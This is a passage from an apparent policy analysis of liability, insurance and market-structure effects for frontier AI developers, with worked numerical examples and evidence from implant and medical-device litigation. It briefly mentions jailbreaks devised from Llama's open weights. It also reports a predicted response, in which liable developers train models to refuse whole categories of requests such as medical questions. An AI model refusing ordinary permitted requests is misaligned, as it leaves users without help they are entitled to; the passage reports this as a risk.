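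Such awards would give a developer a reason to test for weaknesses that could cause a catastrophe, provided those weaknesses also cause lesser accidents. But the developer might instead find a way to prevent only the lesser accidents. If it cut their probability from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent and courts still awarded $100 billion, its expected liability would fall by 90 per cent while the risk of catastrophe stayed the same.

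The court would also have to estimate the chance of something that did not happen, and an estimate ten times too high would turn the $100 billion award into $1 trillion. The best evidence would often be the company's own test results, which makes it riskier for the company to record a worrying one. American constitutional law is another obstacle because the Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards of ten or more times the victim's compensation would be valid. If the smaller accident did $10 million of harm, Weil's award would be 10,000 times the compensation. A legislature might call the payment something else, but would probably still have to defend it in court.

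Economic theory partly supports the idea. In *Product Safety in the Age of AI*, Chen and Hua (2024) analyse products such as self-driving vehicles, in which mistakes by either the AI or its human user can injure third parties. The AI also creates a risk of harm so large that full liability for it is impractical. They find that raising liability for ordinary accidents above the actual harm can make society better off, even if it reduces spending on research and development, because it discourages companies from giving the AI too much autonomy.

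A well-designed liability rule can lead developers to do the right amount of research that makes AI safer in general, but not of research aimed only at the extreme risk. Suppose a product's expected harm is $100 million from ordinary accidents and $1 billion from disasters too large for anyone to pay for. Courts make the company pay 11 times the harm from each ordinary accident. A test that halved both risks would save the company $550 million, which is also its value to society. A test that halved only the risk of disaster would be worth $500 million to society but would save the company nothing.

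Many of the most important frontier tests are of the second kind. Testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, may not prevent any ordinary accidents. In the version of their paper published in The Economic Journal, Chen and Hua conclude that regulation limiting the extreme risk can do better than liability in such cases. They analyze partly autonomous products, not the release of general-purpose AI models, but the distinction seems to carry over, and it supports requiring at least the tests for catastrophic capabilities.

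### Compulsory insurance

A judgment-proof company has little reason to buy insurance voluntarily. In the worked example, the developer with $1 billion expects to lose $50 million if it skips the test and has no insurance. A fair premium for $10 billion of cover would be $500 million, most of which would protect victims rather than the company.

If the law required liability insurance, the same developer would run the test. The fair premium would be $500 million without the test and $100 million with it, so the developer would save $400 million in premiums by spending $54 million on testing and repair, however small its own assets. The insurer would have to know whether the developer had run the test and whether the test was any good. If it charged every developer the same premium, a fully insured company would save nothing by testing, and insurance would weaken its reason to test.

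The best-known evidence that insurance premiums can change behaviour comes from petrol stations. In *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011) studied leaks from underground fuel tanks. Michigan closed a state fund that had paid for clean-ups, so tank owners had to buy private insurance priced according to risk. Leaks fell by more than 20 per cent as owners closed or replaced the tanks most likely to leak. But the insurers had records of many leaks and could see how old a tank was. Insurers have no comparable record of AI catastrophes, and a frontier model may be obsolete before they have collected one.

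Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, expects insurers to make up for this by modelling how a disaster might happen, as nuclear insurers do, and by inspecting developers. Trout adds that competition tends to favour the developers that most underestimate the risk. This strengthens Weil's case for requiring insurance to restrain overconfident developers.

All this depends on insurers selling the cover, because a duty to buy insurance that nobody sells would amount to a ban on release. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that insurers including AIG and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI risks from some business policies. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for insurers, prepared generative AI exclusions for use from January 2026. These exclusions mostly concern businesses that use AI, but insurers that avoid those risks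 may be no more willing to cover a core developer against catastrophe. *Negative Effects from Mandatory AI Liability Insurance*, a policy memo that favours such insurance on balance, lists losses that strike many policyholders at once among the gaps in this insurance. A flaw shared by several models could cause such losses.

Another objection to strict liability is its cost. According to *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, liability insurance often pays for injuries that the victim's own policy, such as health insurance, already covers. Strict liability would greatly increase this duplication, and customers would pay for it through higher prices. They would be worse off unless the gain in safety was worth more to them than the added cost. The argument is strongest for injured customers and weaker for outsiders such as the hospital, or for losses too large for the victims' own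 insurers to bear.

### The nuclear model

The nuclear industry combines liability with insurance and a limit on what anyone has to pay. Trout proposes the same for frontier developers. They would be strictly liable, up to a cap, for an event that caused a catastrophe or easily could have, and would have to insure against that liability. Liability would also be exclusive, so victims could claim only against the developer. This reduces litigation and lets insurers put all their money behind one policy instead of spreading it over separate policies for the developer, its suppliers and its customers.

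In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act, first passed in 1957, governs liability for nuclear accidents. The operator of a large reactor site must carry $500 million of private insurance. If the harm exceeds that, the owners of all the country's large reactors share the excess, up to about $158 million for each reactor. With roughly 95 reactors, this makes about $15.5 billion available for one accident. The operators owe nothing beyond that, and Congress would have to decide what to do.

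A company's assets already limit what it can pay, so a liability cap invites less carelessness than it appears to. Trout argues that a cap well above those assets, with insurance up to the cap, makes the developer bear more of the harm than it does now. In the worked example, a $15.5 billion cap would not affect the test, because the flaw does only $10 billion of harm, but it would matter for a disaster costing $10 trillion. Trout doubts that raising the cap much above $200 billion would make developers more careful, and expects it only to make them do less. But doing less is sometimes the right response to a model that is still dangerous after passing its tests, so a cap weakens strict liability's effect on release decisions.

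A $200 billion cap would also require 400 times as much insurance as a nuclear site buys from private insurers. Most of the Price-Anderson money comes from other reactor owners after an accident, but only a handful of frontier AI developers could contribute to a similar fund.

Inspection is the strongest part of the nuclear comparison. Nuclear plants are visited by specialised engineers from their insurers and by inspectors from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry's self-regulatory body. Trout cites a case in which a power company ignored warnings, the institute shared them with the company's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive lost his job. An AI inspectorate with similar influence could insist on tests and see the results before release. However, nuclear plants also need a federal licence and their operators face the threat of further regulation,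 so liability and insurance are not the only reasons for the inspections. Making the developer exclusively liable would also remove a deployer's reason to watch for misuse.

### Making rivals share the bill

Friedman's proposal extends the part of the nuclear scheme in which other companies pay. If a frontier developer caused a catastrophe and could not cover the damages, the other frontier developers would have to pay the rest. State insurance guaranty associations already do something similar when an insurer fails. Each company's share would depend on a rough measure of its risk, based on figures such as computing power, model size and AI revenue.

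Suppose there are four developers, and the one with the risky model has only $1 billion. If its flaw does $10 billion of harm, the other three split the remaining $9 billion, owing $3 billion each. The risky developer still loses $14 million by testing, so sharing the bill does not itself give it a reason to test. But its test would save each of the others $120 million in expected payments, or $360 million in all, so they could pay the $54 million for testing and repair and still be far better off.

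Friedman expects companies that share liability to agree on safety standards, bring in outside auditors and share tools that make models safer. A developer that invents such a tool now gains little by giving it to a competitor, but under shared liability it would gain because the competitor's accident would cost it money. He suggests exempting these agreements from competition law so that companies could make them without fear of prosecution. Shared liability and the exemption could also ease the race to release first, since each developer could lose money from a rival's haste and could negotiate with the rival about it.

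The three companies might not manage it. Each would prefer the other two to pay, and the risky developer might not let competitors examine an unreleased model. A large company could also use safety as an excuse to slow a smaller one down, which is a good reason to leave the inspection to outside testers. A more basic weakness of the proposed formula is that computing power, model size and revenue measure a developer's size rather than how well it tests, so a careful company would pay as much as a careless one of the same size. A formula that included independent test results would reward testing directly, if the tests were hard to game.

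The scheme might also make a developer more careless, if it expected its rivals to cover its mistakes. Friedman's main answer is that rivals would pay only after the responsible company had exhausted its own assets. The company would have no less to lose than it does today, and its rivals would bear the cost that now falls on victims. He is not sure that this is always wise, since bankruptcy might destroy useful safety work or put dangerous technology in less scrupulous hands. Alternatives he considers include having rivals pay only the damages above a fixed sum, and treating their payments as a loan.

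Shared liability makes more money available to compensate victims, but not an unlimited amount. Four companies with $500 billion each could together pay for the damage from Hurricane Katrina many times over, but not for a $16 trillion pandemic. Shared liability also depends on victims winning their lawsuits. As Friedman acknowledges, developers would have little reason to watch one another if courts rarely held any of them liable.

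## How liability could favour large developers, and how it could favour small ones

Shared liability suits an industry with a few rich companies. Critics of strict liability fear it would create such an industry, because large companies can bear the costs more easily than start-ups. But a start-up with little money has little to lose in court, which can let it undercut a more careful rival.

### Costs that do not shrink with sales

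Some costs of liability are about the same for every developer. A search for jailbreaks needs roughly as many experts and chips whether the model will have a million customers or a hundred million, and lawyers do not charge small developers less. If these fixed costs came to $100 million a year, they would equal 0.2 per cent of revenue for a developer with $50 billion in sales and 20 per cent for one with $500 million. The large developer could recover the money with a price rise that its customers would barely notice, while the small one might have to stop training its own models.

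Expected damages, by contrast, tend to grow with use. If every $100 of sales brings $1 of expected harm to outsiders, the large developer expects to pay $500 million and the small one $5 million. Each expects to pay 1 per cent of its revenue, so damages of this kind favour neither developer.

Strict liability also lets each developer decide whether a test is worth its price. Suppose a $100 million test would halve the harm. It would save the large developer $250 million in damages and the small one $2.5 million, so only the large developer would run it. A law that required the test would make the small developer spend $100 million to avoid $2.5 million in damages.

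| Cost of the test plus expected damages | Large developer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, with testing left to the developer | $350m (0.7% of revenue) | $5m (1%) |
| Strict liability, with the test required by law | $350m (0.7%) | $102.5m (20.5%) |

A uniform testing requirement therefore threatens small developers far more than strict liability does. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026), a paper on the political economy of responsible AI, cites earlier work suggesting that the cost of complying with regulation can reinforce concentration. Negligence probably falls in between. A court might excuse a small company for skipping a test that costs more than the harm it would prevent, but courts rely heavily on industry practice, which the largest developers do the most to set.

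This argument assumes that harm grows with sales. But someone who wants help with a biological weapon needs only one model that will give it, and might well choose an obscure one with weak safeguards. If the small developer's model were expected to cause $500 million of harm, as much as the large developer's, society would want the small developer to run the test. The test and the remaining damages would cost it $350 million, or 70 per cent of its revenue. Few businesses could pay that, but a business that does so much harm for so little revenue may not be worth keeping.

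### Insurance and promises to customers

A large company can often do without an insurer. A 1 per cent annual chance of a $200 million claim costs $2 million a year on average, and a developer with $50 billion in revenue could pay the claim itself. The same claim might ruin a small developer, so it buys cover, and the insurer adds its own expenses and profit to the premium. If the premium is $3 million, the small developer pays 50 per cent more for the same risk. A newcomer may pay even more than that, because it has no claims history for an insurer to judge how careful it is. Good test results could partly make up for the missing history.

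Sometimes a company cannot buy cover at all. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites an April 2026 news report that state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80 per cent of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. Such exclusions make little difference to a company that insures itself.

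Business customers also want to know who will pay if a model causes them a loss. According to Hyperdimensional, cloud computing companies routinely promise to cover customers' losses from low-risk uses, often from their own insurance funds. A start-up can make the same promise, but customers may doubt that it could pay. For catastrophic harm, the ARCH Act would reduce large companies' advantage, because it does not make deployers liable and they would have less need of such a promise. The Future of Life Institute complains about contracts in which frontier developers instead push responsibility onto smaller firms that can do little to test or fix the underlying model.

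Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, in *Old Moats for New Models*, list six assets that could let established AI companies keep newcomers out, including computing, private training data, and safety and governance procedures. They expect start-ups to build applications on models that a few incumbents control, much as app makers depend on the owners of smartphone operating systems. Strict liability would make good safety procedures more valuable, and so might make them a stronger barrier to newcomers.

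### The advantage of having little to lose

The judgment-proof problem, by contrast, favours developers with few assets. Suppose two developers each have a million customers, and both of their models carry the risk in the worked example. The first could pay $10 billion in damages, so it tests and repairs its model. Testing, repairs and the remaining expected damages cost it $154 million, or $154 per customer. The second has only $50 million. It skips the test and faces a 5 per cent chance of losing everything, which costs it $2.5 million on average, or $2.50 per customer. It can therefore charge each customer about $150 less than the first developer while exposing outsiders to five times as much expected harm.

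Strict liability could then shift business towards the developer it deters least.

A large company could try to reduce its liability by paying a small, separate firm to train or release its riskiest models, just as it might hire a contractor to run dangerous tests. Economists have looked for this pattern in other hazardous industries. The ARCH Act covers companies that control a frontier model, which would probably include a parent company that directs its subsidiary's work but not a customer that only pays for access.

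The size of the harm determines which effect is stronger. A start-up with several hundred million dollars in assets would have to pay a $20 million claim in full and bear the fixed costs as well, so liability for ordinary accidents probably favours large developers. If the harm runs to billions, the start-up can ignore most of it, because it can't lose more than its assets. The worst outcome would be a rule that drove out careful small developers and left the careless ones.

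### How concentrated frontier development already is

A few companies already have most of the resources needed to compete at the frontier. In *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), the research institute Epoch AI estimated how much computing capacity five leading developers used at the end of 2025. It measured capacity in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip.

| Developer | Best estimate (million H100 equivalents) | 90% range |
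|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI (also known as xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

OpenAI and Anthropic own very few AI chips and rent them from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. But most of the world's capacity probably doesn't go to frontier AI, so a newcomer's main difficulty may be paying for chips rather than finding them.

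OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The $100 million in fixed costs from the earlier example would be 0.2 per cent of OpenAI's computing budget and about what Anthropic spends on computing each day. Liability costs on this scale would hardly affect who can compete with the two companies.

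Nobody has measured exactly how much of the concentration comes from computing costs. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, attributed it largely to the fixed costs of development, the largest of which is computing. They cited an estimate that computing made up about three-quarters of the $630 million cost of Google's first Gemini model. Fixed costs matter more in AI than in many industries because one model can serve customers in many fields. The sums have grown a great deal since then, and Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes plans by the largest developers for infrastructure costing tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, well beyond their current profits.

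Customer spending is concentrated too. The Decoder reports that Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, surveyed 100 executives at large companies and found that OpenAI received about 56 per cent of their spending on models. The executives expected OpenAI's share to be 53 per cent in 2026 and Anthropic and Google to have 18 per cent each, which would leave 11 per cent for everyone else.

Use of AI models is spread more widely among developers than revenue is. Fortune (2026) reports that at one point in mid-July 2026, Chinese companies supplied all five of the most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can choose among models. OpenRouter is only one marketplace, and China's six leading AI companies earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. But their models are cheap, and in Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight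 insurgency* (2026), Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, says cheaper models are good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less. An additional $100 million a year would matter most to developers like these, which are a little behind the frontier and charge low prices.

### Open-weight developers

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can add expected damages to its price. If expected harm is $20 per user, it can charge each user $20 more. An open-weight developer cannot do this, because people download the model for free and pass on copies that it cannot recall. With 10 million users, it would expect to owe $200 million and would have to cover that with other income, such as from paid services. Under strict liability, its main choice is therefore whether and when to publish the model.

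This disadvantage partly reflects a real danger. Korinek and Vipra point out that free distribution gives the public the greatest benefit from an existing model, since another copy costs almost nothing, and lets others improve it. But they also note that programmers used the published parameters of Meta's Llama to devise attacks that got past the safeguards of other companies' closed models. An open release can thus increase what a closed developer owes. If the stranger in the hospital case had found his jailbreak this way, the hospital might have a claim against both developers, although the open model's part in the attack would be hard to prove.

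Liability would also give an open-weight developer a reason to delay publishing a model's parameters. The developer could first run the model on its own servers, then publish the parameters once software companies had fixed the flaws the model could find. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimated that open-weight models were four months behind the best closed ones in general ability. An October update put the gap in cyber capability at six to seven months, so defenders with access to the best closed models already have some time to prepare.

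Large companies would feel the most pressure to wait, since they could pay the damages. Azoulay and colleagues thought the best hope for open AI was a "rogue" technology giant, most obviously Meta, that gave models away to weaken its competitors. Such a company would risk far more under strict liability than a small laboratory that published a similar model. The rule could shift open releases towards developers with little money or developers in other countries.

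### Developers abroad

An American court can order a Chinese developer to pay damages, but it may be unable to enforce the order unless the developer has assets in the United States. Chinese developers are also close behind American ones. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in May 2026 that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Axios reports that ten weeks later the Chinese company Moonshot released a model that rivalled leading American ones on key benchmarks. Amodei could still be right, because general benchmarks do not measure dangerous cyber capabilities, and the October estimate for open-weight models is consistent with the lower end of his range.

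Suppose an American and a foreign developer offer similar models, and harm grows in proportion to use. If everyone used the American model, the expected harm would be $500 million without the test in the worked example and $100 million with it. Now suppose strict liability leads the American developer to test its model and raise its price, and 30 per cent of users switch to the untested foreign model. The total expected harm is then $220 million, which is much less than $500 million but more than $100 million. Foreign competition is therefore a weak argument against making developers pay if they would otherwise not test at all. It is a stronger argument against moving from negligence to strict liability if negligence already leads them to run the test.

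Making deployers liable would help close this gap. Under the AI LEAD Act, a deployer would be liable in place of a developer the court could not reach, so an American firm that built a product on a foreign model would have reason to test the model or insist on seeing test results. The ARCH Act exempts deployers, so it would not create this incentive. Neither bill would affect an attacker who downloads a foreign model and runs it himself.

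### What investors and start-ups object to

a16z's *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI* makes the case for what the firm calls "Little Tech". Many start-ups do not employ even one lawyer, so a lawsuit takes their founders away from the product even if the claim is weak. Their larger rivals can afford years of litigation. a16z warns that badly designed rules could create a "liability cartel" of companies rich enough to survive the lawsuits. It also expects developers to protect themselves by refusing whole categories of requests, which would make their models less useful to everyone.

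The firm wants governments to enforce existing law against people who do harm with AI, and it proposes a presumption that users are liable for whatever they prompt a model to produce. It does not ask for immunity, and a victim could overcome this presumption if the developer was clearly at fault, for example by designing a product for wrongdoing. The firm argues that holding developers responsible for misuse would make them limit what users can do, and so discourage them from publishing open models.

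Another a16z essay is harsher about the motives of safety campaigners, describing a coalition of "baptists and bootleggers" in which idealists who want to protect the public work alongside opportunists who want to protect their market share. This does not fit the evidence on liability very well, because OpenAI, the largest incumbent, supported the Illinois bill that would have shielded developers from liability for catastrophes. a16z also has its own interest in large developers, because it has invested in OpenAI.

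Supporters of liability reply that their proposals leave most start-ups alone, but the two sides are partly talking about different companies. The Future of Life Institute says its ARCH Act would not apply to ordinary software developers, university researchers, start-ups or end users. That is true of start-ups that build products on another company's model, and they might welcome a law that stopped their supplier from passing the costs of a catastrophe on to them. But a well-funded start-up that trained its own model above the computing threshold would be a frontier developer under the Act, however few employees it had.

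Many of a16z's complaints about compliance costs concern audits and impact assessments, which strict liability does not require. Its complaint about legal fees is more relevant. Under strict liability, the two sides would not have to argue over whether the developer was careful, which could make cases shorter. But a developer might also face more cases, because victims who could not have proved carelessness would now sue.

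a16z's alternative works poorly for the hospital. The liable user would be the stranger, whom nobody can find, and a developer that had merely skipped a test might not be clearly enough at fault to overcome the presumption. If so, liability would give the developer no reason to look for jailbreaks.

### Rules that leave room for new developers

Size thresholds are the simplest protection for small companies. A threshold based on revenue is risky, because a company can train a dangerous model or give one away before it has any sales. The ARCH Act instead uses the amount of computation used to train the model, with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. If an H100 sustains 400 trillion operations per second and costs $2 an hour (both rough figures), a training run of that size would take about 69 million H100-hours and cost nearly $140 million. This threshold excludes most start-ups, but the $100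 million of fixed costs discussed earlier would still add about 70 per cent to the cost of the cheapest run the Act covers.

A company just below any threshold has no added incentive to test, and one near it may stop training early to stay exempt. As chips improve, a fixed threshold will come to cover smaller companies, and better training methods may produce dangerous models below it. Lawmakers would have to revise the threshold often.

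**Caps on damages** would give small developers little direct protection. a16z suggests a cap, along with a deadline for claims counted from a product's release. With a $1 billion cap, the test in the worked example would save at most $40 million in expected damages and cost $54 million, so even the richest developer would skip it. A start-up with $300 million would gain nothing directly, because it could not pay more than that anyway. A cap would help it mainly by making insurance cheaper.

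a16z would also make each defendant pay only for its own share of the fault, and says this matters most for start-ups. Suppose a court finds the small software firm 60 per cent responsible for the hospital's $3 million loss and the core developer 40 per cent. If the software firm has no money, the hospital recovers $1.2 million under this rule. If either defendant can be made to pay everything, the developer pays the full $3 million. In a case like this, the rule that a16z proposes protects the larger company at the victim's expense.

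a16z's procedural proposals do less damage to the incentive to test. Courts could dismiss weak claims early, or make people who bring frivolous ones pay the defendant's legal fees. These steps would reduce a fixed cost without reducing the damages for real harm, but a court might dismiss a good claim before the victim had seen the developer's test records. a16z would also give some legal protection to developers that promptly report failures to a federal agency, which would make it safer for companies of any size to look for problems.

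**Pooled insurance** could supply cover that ordinary insurers will not sell. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) proposes a mutual, a not-for-profit insurer that frontier developers would own and use to insure one another, as nuclear power companies already do. The mutual could also sell catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn interest but lose money if a disaster happens. This would draw on capital markets, which have much more money than the insurance industry. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) suggests that developers could lend their engineers to such a mutual to help judge risks, and expects premiums to be high but affordable for the major developers.

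A newcomer might not be able to afford premiums based on risk. A fair premium for the model in the worked example would be $100 million after testing, or 20 per cent of revenue for the developer with $500 million in sales. The mutual could charge according to revenue instead. If its only members were this developer and the one with $50 billion, the smaller one would pay about 1 per cent of the total. But if the smaller developer then skipped the test, the pool's expected losses would rise by $400 million and that developer's premium by only about $4 million, so it would not spend $54 million on testing and repair. A fixed government grant towards the newcomer's risk-based premium would be better, because the newcomer would still save the full $400 million by testing.

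A mutual would also let established developers overcharge a competitor or refuse to admit it. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) notes that competition policy can help prevent power from concentrating in a few large companies, and that the AI industry already has a concentration problem. Lawmakers who allow a mutual could require it to admit any developer on published terms.

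**Shared testing facilities** would spread the fixed cost of testing across developers. If ten developers shared a $100 million laboratory equally, each would pay $10 million, or 2 per cent of the small developer's revenue instead of 20 per cent. Azoulay and colleagues recommend policies of this kind, which would give many companies access to assets that only incumbents can now afford. Cheaper tests would also lead a strictly liable developer to run more of them. A liability cap has the opposite effect because it reduces the damages a developer can avoid by testing.

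The facility would need enough staff to avoid long queues, and strong protection for unreleased models. Developers should also keep running some of their own tests, because companies that all rely on the same facility will miss the same flaws. Passing the facility's tests should not protect a developer from lawsuits, or the scheme would become one of the legal protections that critics say reward paperwork.

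### Whether fewer developers would be safer

If liability reduced the number of developers, the pressure to release first might ease. In the earlier example of a race, a two-month test was worth $346 million to a developer, but its model would lose $600 million in value if a rival released a similar one first. Suppose each rival has a 20 per cent chance of doing so during the test. With four rivals, the expected loss from waiting is about $354 million, so the developer skips the test. With three, the expected loss is about $293 million, so it runs the test.

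Fewer models would also give attackers fewer opportunities. If each of five models has a 1 per cent chance of a hidden flaw that an attacker could use, there is nearly a 5 per cent chance that at least one of them has such a flaw. With two models, the chance is about 2 per cent.

But concentration is also dangerous, because a flaw in one widely used model could affect many industries at once, as Korinek and Vipra warn. Suppose five developers each have a 1 per cent chance of causing $10 billion of harm, while a single company serving all their customers would have a 1 per cent chance of causing $50 billion. The expected harm is $500 million in both cases. If each of the five developers had $10 billion, it could pay for its own accident, but a single company with $20 billion could pay only two-fifths of the damages and would have less reason to prevent the accident. Figueroa and colleagues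 found that a monopolist may also search less thoroughly than several rivals combined.

Korinek and Vipra conclude that both competition and monopoly can undermine safety, and that a monopoly would allow more careful development only if a responsible company held it. Liability favours responsible companies imprecisely, because it could drive out a careful start-up that cannot afford the fixed costs while leaving a careless one with no assets to lose in business.

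It would also probably drive out the developers who matter least to competition at the frontier. The five companies in Epoch AI's table can easily afford $100 million a year, so they would keep competing with one another. Smaller American developers behind the frontier are the most likely to leave. Their departure might ease some of the pressure on the leaders, but most of it would still come from Chinese open-weight developers. Customers would have fewer cheap models, and safety would improve little unless the departing developers had been unusually careless.

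Fewer, richer developers would also have more influence over the law. Korinek and Vipra expect the stakes in a concentrated market to encourage lobbying to keep competitors out and to stop governments from regulating harm to third parties. A few dominant developers might in time persuade legislatures to cap the damages they owe, and a low enough cap would remove their financial reason to test.

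## What liability did to safety and market structure in other industries

Congress has reduced companies' liability for suppliers of implant materials and makers of light aircraft and vaccines. In other industries, liability has grown suddenly. Economists have compared what companies did before and after such changes, and their results help check predictions that liability will make companies test more, abandon risky products or stop inventing.

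### Suppliers that stopped selling to implant makers

In the 1980s the American company Vitek was the leading maker of artificial jaw joints. Each one contained about five cents' worth of material from the chemical company DuPont. Surgeons later noticed that the implants were breaking up and that patients were losing bone. After Vitek filed for bankruptcy in June 1990, its patients filed 651 lawsuits against DuPont in more than 40 states. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but the litigation took ten years and cost it over $40 million, thousands of times what it had earned from jaw implants. Suppliers of silicone for breast implants faced similar suits.

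Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, studied how liability risk affected medical implants, from heart valves to artificial hips. Many of these implants used materials from the same few suppliers, who earned almost nothing from this market. In a letter of January 1993, which Galasso and Luo reproduce, DuPont told customers that it would phase out sales for permanent implants within about a year. Dow Chemical and Dow Corning had already stopped. In an industry survey, about 60 per cent of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits.

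Galasso and Luo counted US patent applications from 1985 to 1995 in 2,696 narrow fields of medical technology. They compared fields in which at least 80 per cent of patents concerned implants with all other fields. They left out jaw and breast implants so that the results would not simply reflect the collapse of those two discredited products. After 1990, the average implant field produced 0.56 fewer patents a year than expected from the comparison, a fall of 36 per cent. In their preferred analysis of Food and Drug Administration (FDA) data, applications to sell new high-risk implants fell by about half.

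Hospital records showed no significant fall in implant operations relative to others, which suggests that the decline in patenting did not come from patients becoming afraid of implants. Foreign companies, which could more easily buy from suppliers outside the United States, also cut their implant patenting less than American companies did. Both findings suggest that the loss of materials was an important cause. Patenting fell among inventors of every size, but less among the six largest companies, perhaps because they could offer suppliers better insurance and contracts.

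Galasso and Luo explain the withdrawal with a simple model. Suppose device makers value a new material at between $0 and $1 million each, spread evenly, and its only supplier has no production costs. The supplier charges $500,000, and half the device makers buy. If each sale also brings $400,000 in expected legal costs, the supplier charges $700,000 and only 30 per cent buy. Once the legal costs reach $1 million, no customer would pay enough to cover them, so the supplier leaves. It can keep inventing as long as its other markets pay for the research, and polymer patents did not fall, even at DuPont.

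In 1998 Congress passed the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act, which lets suppliers of raw materials or components have a claim dismissed early if they took no part in designing, testing or producing an implant and the material itself was not defective. Implant patenting caught up with patenting of other devices within four or five years but did not then exceed it, so the inventions missing from the 1990s were probably lost rather than delayed. Galasso and Luo consider this evidence only suggestive, because device makers were also finding new suppliers and promising to cover suppliers' legal costs.

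The missing devices cost patients, hospitals and manufacturers at least an estimated $4.1 billion a year in lost benefits. That figure does not fully count the injuries some of those devices might have caused, so it cannot show whether society lost overall.

### How far a core developer resembles DuPont

Galasso and Luo say the same thing could happen in AI. A frontier model, like a polymer, goes into many products whose risks the supplier cannot easily predict. Many of the firms that build these products are small and might go bankrupt after an accident. The victims would then seek compensation from the model's supplier.

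But DuPont had no practical way to make a jaw implant safer, whereas a core developer can test and repair its model. Suppose a developer earns $20 million a year from medical start-ups and expects to pay $50 million for the harm their products do. If it cannot reduce the harm, it will stop selling to them. If $10 million of testing and repairs would cut the damages to $5 million, it will do the work and keep the customers, because it will still make $5 million.

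DuPont also gave up very little by leaving. OpenAI and Anthropic could not leave AI in the same way, but they could drop a small, risky part of the market by banning medical products in their terms of use or training their models to refuse medical questions. The implant case supports Ramakrishnan's worry that strictly liable developers would refuse useful requests. It is much weaker evidence that they would stop releasing frontier models.

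It is also little help in choosing between strict liability and negligence. DuPont won its trials, so most of its loss seems to have come from defending itself, which companies have to do under either rule.

Copying the 1998 law would be a poor choice for AI. A developer that tested how its model behaved in a customer's medical product might lose protection it would have kept by not testing. The exemption would also fit core developers badly, because a weakness to jailbreaks is arguably a defect in the "material" itself.

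### Research spending and safer products

The implant suppliers faced an extreme and sudden risk. *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) examined more ordinary levels of liability by comparing large American manufacturers in the 1980s. At low to moderate expected liability costs, companies with higher costs spent a larger share of sales on research. At the sample average, liability raised that share by 15 per cent, for example from 4 per cent of sales to 4.6 per cent. At very high costs, the effect turned negative.

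This pattern makes economic sense because a company can reduce moderate damages by designing a safer product, but has no reason to develop one if damages would exceed the profits from even the safer version. The effect was stronger for research on products than on manufacturing processes, which also fits the idea that companies were improving their designs.

However, the comparison does not prove that liability caused the research. Launching many new products may itself require more research and more insurance. Research budgets also pay for making products faster or cheaper, so a 15 per cent rise might include little extra testing. No one knows a frontier developer's expected damages well enough to say whether they would fall below or above the point at which the effect reverses.

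Holding a product's users liable can also encourage research. Galasso and Luo found in *Tort Reform and Innovation* that inventors patented fewer medical devices after states limited healthcare providers' liability. The effect was strongest in the medical fields with the highest risk of malpractice claims. Doctors who might be sued presumably want safer equipment, which gives manufacturers a reason to invent it. Making deployers liable might likewise lead them to demand better-tested models. As in De Chiara and colleagues' analysis, this would work only if deployers could see how reliable a model was.

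A later study, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024), looked at companies that had actually been sued. It followed 45 leading medical device companies from 1995 to 2020. While a company was defending a large set of lawsuits over one type of device, it was about 40 per cent less likely to apply to the FDA to sell a new device of that type. Competitors selling the same type of device were also less likely to apply, but the drop was smaller. The effect did not spread to other types of device and ended soon after the litigation did. The companies' patenting did not slow down.

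Lawsuits can delay new products by using up money and managers' time. Lawyers also advise companies to be careful about redesigning a product during litigation, because the change might serve as evidence that the original was defective. This concern resembles the fear that a worrying test result will help a plaintiff.

Devices introduced during or after the litigation were safer than earlier ones. Galasso and Luo measured safety by the share of problem reports that involved death or injury, and by whether patents mentioned safety features. Better testing may have contributed, but so may better designs or a decision to drop the riskiest products.

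The study also used two features of American regulation to check whether lawsuits were causing the delays. For 20 years, the FDA kept some accident reports in an undisclosed database, and public access to such reports substantially affected the likelihood of a lawsuit. In 2008, the Supreme Court confirmed in *Riegel v. Medtronic* that federal law takes precedence over state law for devices that have passed the FDA's strictest review, and litigation over those devices fell. In both cases, the analysis confirmed that litigation reduced new product introductions.

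The protection *Riegel* gave device makers resembles the one Ball proposes for certified developers, except that the device makers first had to satisfy a federal agency. The hidden database matters for AI because strict liability may have little effect if victims never learn that a model has caused similar accidents elsewhere.

### Chemical spills and small firms

Toxic spills are more like the attack on the hospital than implants are, because spills often injure outsiders, while implants mostly injure the patients who receive them. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* compares spills across American states and over time, using differences in state laws on contaminated sites. Some of these laws made polluters strictly liable.

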